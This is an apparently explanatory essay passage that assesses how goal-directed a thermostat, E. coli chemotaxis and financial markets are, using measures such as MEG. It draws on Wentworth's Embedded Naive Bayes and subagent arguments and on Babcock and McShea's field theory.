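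Evolution shaped the bacterium's policy, much as designers shaped the thermostat's. The review *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* (Colin, Ni and colleagues, 2021) reports that *E. coli*'s strongest attractants tend to be the nutrients it consumes first. Bacteria that became able to digest certain pollutants also seem to have evolved to swim towards them. The policy therefore appears to depend on its consequences over many generations, even if no single cell revises it.

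Two findings complicate this verdict. Some chemicals affect swimming by changing the cell's metabolism or energy supply, so in those cases the cell does respond to what the chemical does to it. *E. coli* also makes more of its swimming machinery when its food is poor and less when its food is rich. Building and running this machinery takes up to several percent of the cell's protein and energy, and swimming benefits a hungry cell more. This looks like a policy that changes with the value of its effects, but it could equally be one fixed rule that takes food quality as an observation. The example of the investor and the guarantee has the same ambiguity.

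### How goal-directed the bacterium is

The bacterium's behaviour is noisy, so a rough estimate of its MEG score for each choice is low. Suppose it either carries on or tumbles every 0.7 seconds, and we count both kinds of mistake equally. With the invented run times above, it carries on about 56% of the time when conditions are improving and tumbles about 58% of the time when they are getting worse. It therefore makes the better choice about 57% of the time, which scores only about 0.014 bits, compared with 0.53 for the mouse that took the better path 90% of the time. But the bacterium makes over 5,000 such choices an hour, so it scores about 70 bits over the hour.

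MeAsp helps to identify the bacterium's goal. If MeAsp is the only attractant present, the cell can't get food however it swims, so the score for "get food" is 0, but the score for "reach more attractant" is still positive. "Reach more attractant" therefore predicts an individual cell's behaviour better, although "get food" explains why its ancestors evolved that behaviour.

Moving toward a chemical with no food value isn't always a mistake. Colin and colleagues describe another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, that seems to follow amino acids and alcohol mainly because they lead to plant roots or decaying matter. An investigator who tested only whether it could live on alcohol would misunderstand what the response is for.

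### Changing the bacterium's environment

Neumann and colleagues found that adaptation is usually inexact, although it is often described as exact. It was most precise for aspartate and MeAsp, but for every attractant, precision fell as the stimulus got stronger. The likely reason is that each receptor has only four or five main places for methyl groups. Once these are nearly full, $m$ can't rise any further and the equation above no longer holds. Results from cells without CheB, whose receptors are already almost fully modified, support this explanation. In these cells, attractant reduced CheA's activity at high concentrations, which roughly matched those at which normal cells failed to adapt, although normal cells began to lose precision at lower concentrations.

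Neumann and colleagues simulated 4,000 cells swimming towards a peak of MeAsp. Even cells that adapted imprecisely, recovering only about 60% of their normal activity, approached the peak almost as fast as cells that adapted precisely. They were worse at staying there, however, so they ended up spread out around it.

The amino acids serine and cysteine are harder cases. *E. coli* swims towards both, but concentrations above about 0.1 millimolar slow its growth in a simple medium. Its adaptation fails badly in the same range, so it hardly tumbles and can't keep following the gradient. Neumann and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favoured this failure because it keeps cells away from harmful concentrations. If so, the limitation serves a goal. But adaptation also becomes less precise with harmless attractants, so the failure could be a limit of the machinery that happens to be useful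 here.

Colin and colleagues also describe theoretical work on why the response has the form it does. A cell that reacts strongly to improvements climbs quickly, while one that adapts well can stay near the best spot. The theory found that *E. coli*'s compromise gives the best result in the worst case:

$$\max_{r}\;\min_{c}\; N(r, c)$$

where $r$ is a way of responding, $c$ is a pattern of concentrations and $N$ is the amount of food the cell gets. Suppose one response gets 10 units of food in a steep gradient and 1 in a shallow one, while another gets 4 in both. The second is better by this standard, because its worst result is 4. Universal intelligence would instead use a weighted average, which might favour the first.

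The bacterium has a limited form of generality, because its single rule produces different paths in different gradients. If food spreads round a barrier, the bacterium will follow the gradient round it, which the iron filings could not do. But it has no other method to try if the gradient leads it to something useless.

### Whether a bacterium has definite beliefs

Wentworth hoped to work out what *E. coli* wants and how it represents the world, as practice for doing the same with people. A commenter doubted there was anything definite to find. He thought we attribute wants and beliefs to the bacterium because doing so is convenient, and that several such descriptions may be useful for different purposes, with none clearly best.

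Wentworth's answer was an argument he called "Embedded Naive Bayes". It starts with a seismologist who has many unreliable earthquake sensors. She gives each sensor one score for when it goes off and another for when it is silent, and adds up the scores. She may know no statistics, but her method is equivalent to a probability model known as Naive Bayes. This model assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, and it combines their readings $x_1, x_2, \dots$ by addition:

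$$\log\frac{P(\text{quake} \mid x)}{P(\text{no quake} \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{quake})}{P(\text{no quake})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{quake})}{P(x_i \mid \text{no quake})}$$

Each of her scores serves as one term in the sum. She is still using the model, even if it is wrong about earthquakes.

In general, let $f(x)$ be whatever a system computes from its inputs. It contains a Naive Bayes model if there are functions $G$ and $g_i$ and a constant $c$, for each possible state of the hidden quantity, such that

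$$G(f(x)) = c + \sum_i g_i(x_i)$$

for every possible input. Some systems fail. Suppose a lamp lights only when exactly one of two sensors goes off. A signal from the first sensor then turns the lamp on if the second is silent, and off if it isn't, so no fixed score for the first sensor can work. The equation has a solution only if every function in it is constant, in which case neither sensor provides any evidence. A reader pointed out that constants would solve the equation for any system at all. Wentworth agreed that he needed a further assumption to exclude them and wasn't sure which was the right one.

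For the bacterium, the inputs could be the different kinds of receptor, which sit together in clusters, and $f(x)$ could be CheA's activity. If each kind contributes separately to that activity, the equation may well have a solution, with "conditions are getting better" as the hidden quantity. The equation can show that the chemistry combines evidence in the way a belief would, but it doesn't identify the hidden quantity, so it can't show what the belief is about. It also doesn't test whether the bacterium wants anything.

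The commenter also worried that too many models would fit. A model of a person as an agent predicts well, but so does a model of the person and her phone as one agent. Wentworth replied that good abstractions have more structure than this suggests. In a moving fluid, the average density and momentum of each small region are enough to predict those of its neighbours a moment later. If we add more statistics about the particles, or leave out some regions, this can stop being true. He expected that describing people as agents with wants would be similarly special, with few equally good alternatives. He did not prove this, and his prediction did not cover bacteria.

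*E. coli* therefore has at most a very small world model. Its methyl groups and receptors together carry information about whether continuing in the same direction is likely to bring more attractant. They don't contain a map, or seem to represent the cell itself. The cells on glass responded to changes in concentration that their own swimming couldn't have caused. An animal with even a crude model of its own movement could distinguish approaching a smell from having the smell blown towards it.

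### The view that the gradient does the directing

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea hold that a goal-directed system is a small thing guided by a larger field around it, a view they call *field theory*. They reject the assumption that the source of goal-directedness is inside the organism. They recognise goal-directed systems by persistence, the ability to return to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity, the ability to find that course from many starting points.

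The main example is a dung beetle, which uses the pattern of polarised light in the sky to roll its ball away from a dung pile in a straight line. When experimenters blocked beetles' view of the sky with small shields, the beetles got lost. The beetle's brain is necessary, but nothing in it carries up-to-date information about which way to go. Similarly, *E. coli* needs its receptors and motors, but only the gradient contains information about where the food is.

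Babcock and McShea define agency separately, as control by fields inside the system. They conclude that a bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than inside one. Outside the gradient, its own machinery determines everything it does, even though it swims aimlessly and will eventually starve. They also grant some agency to a hurricane, because its rotating winds direct the eye within it.

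The disagreement with Wentworth's account is partly about the word "agency", which Babcock and McShea use for control over oneself, while Wentworth's formula is about reaching goals. In water without a gradient, a bacterium can't affect how much attractant it reaches, so its MEG score is 0. Both sides expect it to move in the same way.

Field theory is right that the cell's chemistry alone doesn't determine where it will go. If someone moves the food, the cell ends up in a different place. The gradient alone doesn't determine this either, since a cell that lacks CheY will not climb the same gradient because its motors get no signal to tumble. Babcock and McShea accept that one has to study the mechanism to know whether something will respond to a field. Part of what makes the bacterium successful lies outside it, so their theory is a useful warning about the boundary, but one still has to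 test what is inside.

### A market that nobody can exploit

In a market, the low-level variables include what each trader owns and wants. The boundary depends on who counts as part of the market. Wentworth told AXRP that many institutions hold shares for years without trading, and he leaves them out because they don't respond to everyday prices.

Wentworth tried to find the utility function of financial markets and concluded that in general they don't have one. He had good reason to expect one, because markets are notoriously hard to exploit, and several theorems appear to show that a system maximises some utility function if nobody can pump resources out of it by trading with it. With a utility function, a market could be modelled in the obvious way, as a single investor who owns everything the traders own. Economists call this a representative agent.

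Suppose Alice and Bob trade peppers $p$ and mushrooms $m$. Alice prefers peppers and Bob prefers mushrooms:

$$U_{\text{Alice}} = 2\ln p + \ln m \qquad U_{\text{Bob}} = \ln p + 2\ln m$$

Here are two ways to divide 60 peppers and 60 mushrooms between them:

| | Alice owns | Bob owns | Value of one mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is richer | 48 peppers, 30 mushrooms | 12 peppers, 30 mushrooms | 0.8 peppers |
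| Bob is richer | 30 peppers, 12 mushrooms | 30 peppers, 48 mushrooms | 1.25 peppers |

In each case, Alice and Bob value a mushroom equally, so they have no reason to trade with each other. Now a stranger offers them one mushroom for one pepper. If Alice is richer, both refuse, because a mushroom is worth less than a pepper to them. If Bob is richer, either would accept. The market owns the same goods in both cases but gives opposite answers, so no single utility function of its total goods can predict what it does. (The example is based on one in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, which contains a mistake in its calculation of the prices.)

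The stranger still can't exploit them. Alice and Bob accept only trades that leave neither worse off, and they have already divided their goods efficiently, so having fewer goods in total would leave at least one of them worse off.

The missing variable is the distribution of wealth. Adding it repairs the abstraction, because the high-level model can then predict the market's answer. The market's actions also depend on their consequences, since Alice and Bob would refuse the deal if they learned that the stranger's mushrooms were rotten. But the market still has no single goal, because it never chooses between the two rows of the table. Neither Alice nor Bob will voluntarily make the other richer at their own expense.

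### A committee in place of a single goal

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* describes such a system as a committee in which every member has a veto. Suppose one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms. They will not swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. They are not indifferent between the two, since an indifferent committee would be willing to swap in either direction. Both members would accept a pizza with both toppings. Nobody can charge them for a series of swaps that ends where it began, because they never agree to a swap that either of them dislikes.

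Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any consistent set of preferences, even if some options can't be compared. If the number of options is finite, a finite committee is enough. He suggests that people may also be closer to committees than to single maximisers, which would fit the common experience of feeling torn between options.

The dialogue, which Nate Soares wrote from conversations with Wentworth, argues that clever traders would not stay in this position. Suppose they are offered one trade in which Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms, and another in which Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both, Alice would gain two peppers overall and Bob would lose nothing, and she could give him one of the peppers. The market therefore misses a guaranteed gain by refusing both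 trades, even though no one can exploit it.

Wentworth was largely persuaded. In 2023 he and a co-author published *Why Not Subagents?*, which argues that a committee's members have a reason to sign contracts that turn them into a single maximiser. In its example, John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John blocks any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni.

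The solution is a randomized contract. Suppose over 100 evenings John would block 40 changes from mushroom to anchovy, and David would block 20 from anchovy to pepperoni. They agree that John will allow half of the changes he would have blocked, and David all of his. They then have anchovy as often as before, because they gain it on 20 evenings and lose it on 20. But they have 20 fewer mushroom pizzas and 20 more pepperoni ones, which suits them both.

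The post lists several limits of this argument. John and David have to agree about which offers are likely. They also have to plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they consider each trade, which is odd unless somebody else, or evolution, designed the arrangement. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* objected that the post considers only one way to act on incomplete preferences, in which each member automatically vetoes anything they rank below the current option. A committee with a different rule might avoid the losses without becoming a single maximiser.

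Real traders also can't write a contract for everything. Soares accepts that many existing systems are worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding exploitation. The post on contracts challenges economists with the argument that if markets have no representative agent, somebody could make money by arranging the missing deals.

Wentworth's formula needs a looser definition of goal-directedness to cover such markets. Where it now requires a system to serve "some utility function", it would have to allow a system to serve several at once, taking only actions that lower none of them. A system with a single utility function is then a special case. Measures such as MEG would need a similar change, because they compare behaviour with one utility function at a time.

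Markets seem to do well on generality. They set prices in wars, droughts and booms, and traders who have never met can respond to the same shortage in different ways. A market's model of itself is partial and unusual. Some prices contain forecasts of other prices, because people trade options, whose value depends on the future price of something else in the market. But no price records how wealth is distributed among the traders, which the example with Alice and Bob showed to be essential.

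The table below gives the results for the three systems. "Experiment" means that researchers have tested the point on real systems. "Judgement" covers everything else, including conclusions from a known design or an invented example.

| Step | Thermostat | *E. coli* | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables and boundary | The box on the wall (judgement) | The cell and its flagella (judgement) | Depends on who counts as a trader (judgement) |
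| Abstraction | Passes in ordinary use (judgement) | Passes, except at high concentrations (experiment) | Passes only if the model includes the distribution of wealth (judgement) |
| Dependence of action on consequences | Fails alone, passes with its designers (judgement) | Mostly fails for one cell (experiment), passes with evolution included (judgement) | Passes because its traders respond (judgement) |
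| Goal-directedness | Borderline (judgement) | Weak in each choice but strong over an hour (judgement) | Several goals, unless contracts combine them (judgement) |
| Generality | Narrow (judgement) | Wide for gradients, but fails for concentrated serine (experiment) | Wide (judgement) |
| Self-model | None (judgement) | No sign of one in cells fixed to glass (experiment, but indirect) | Partial, through prices that depend on other prices (judgement) |
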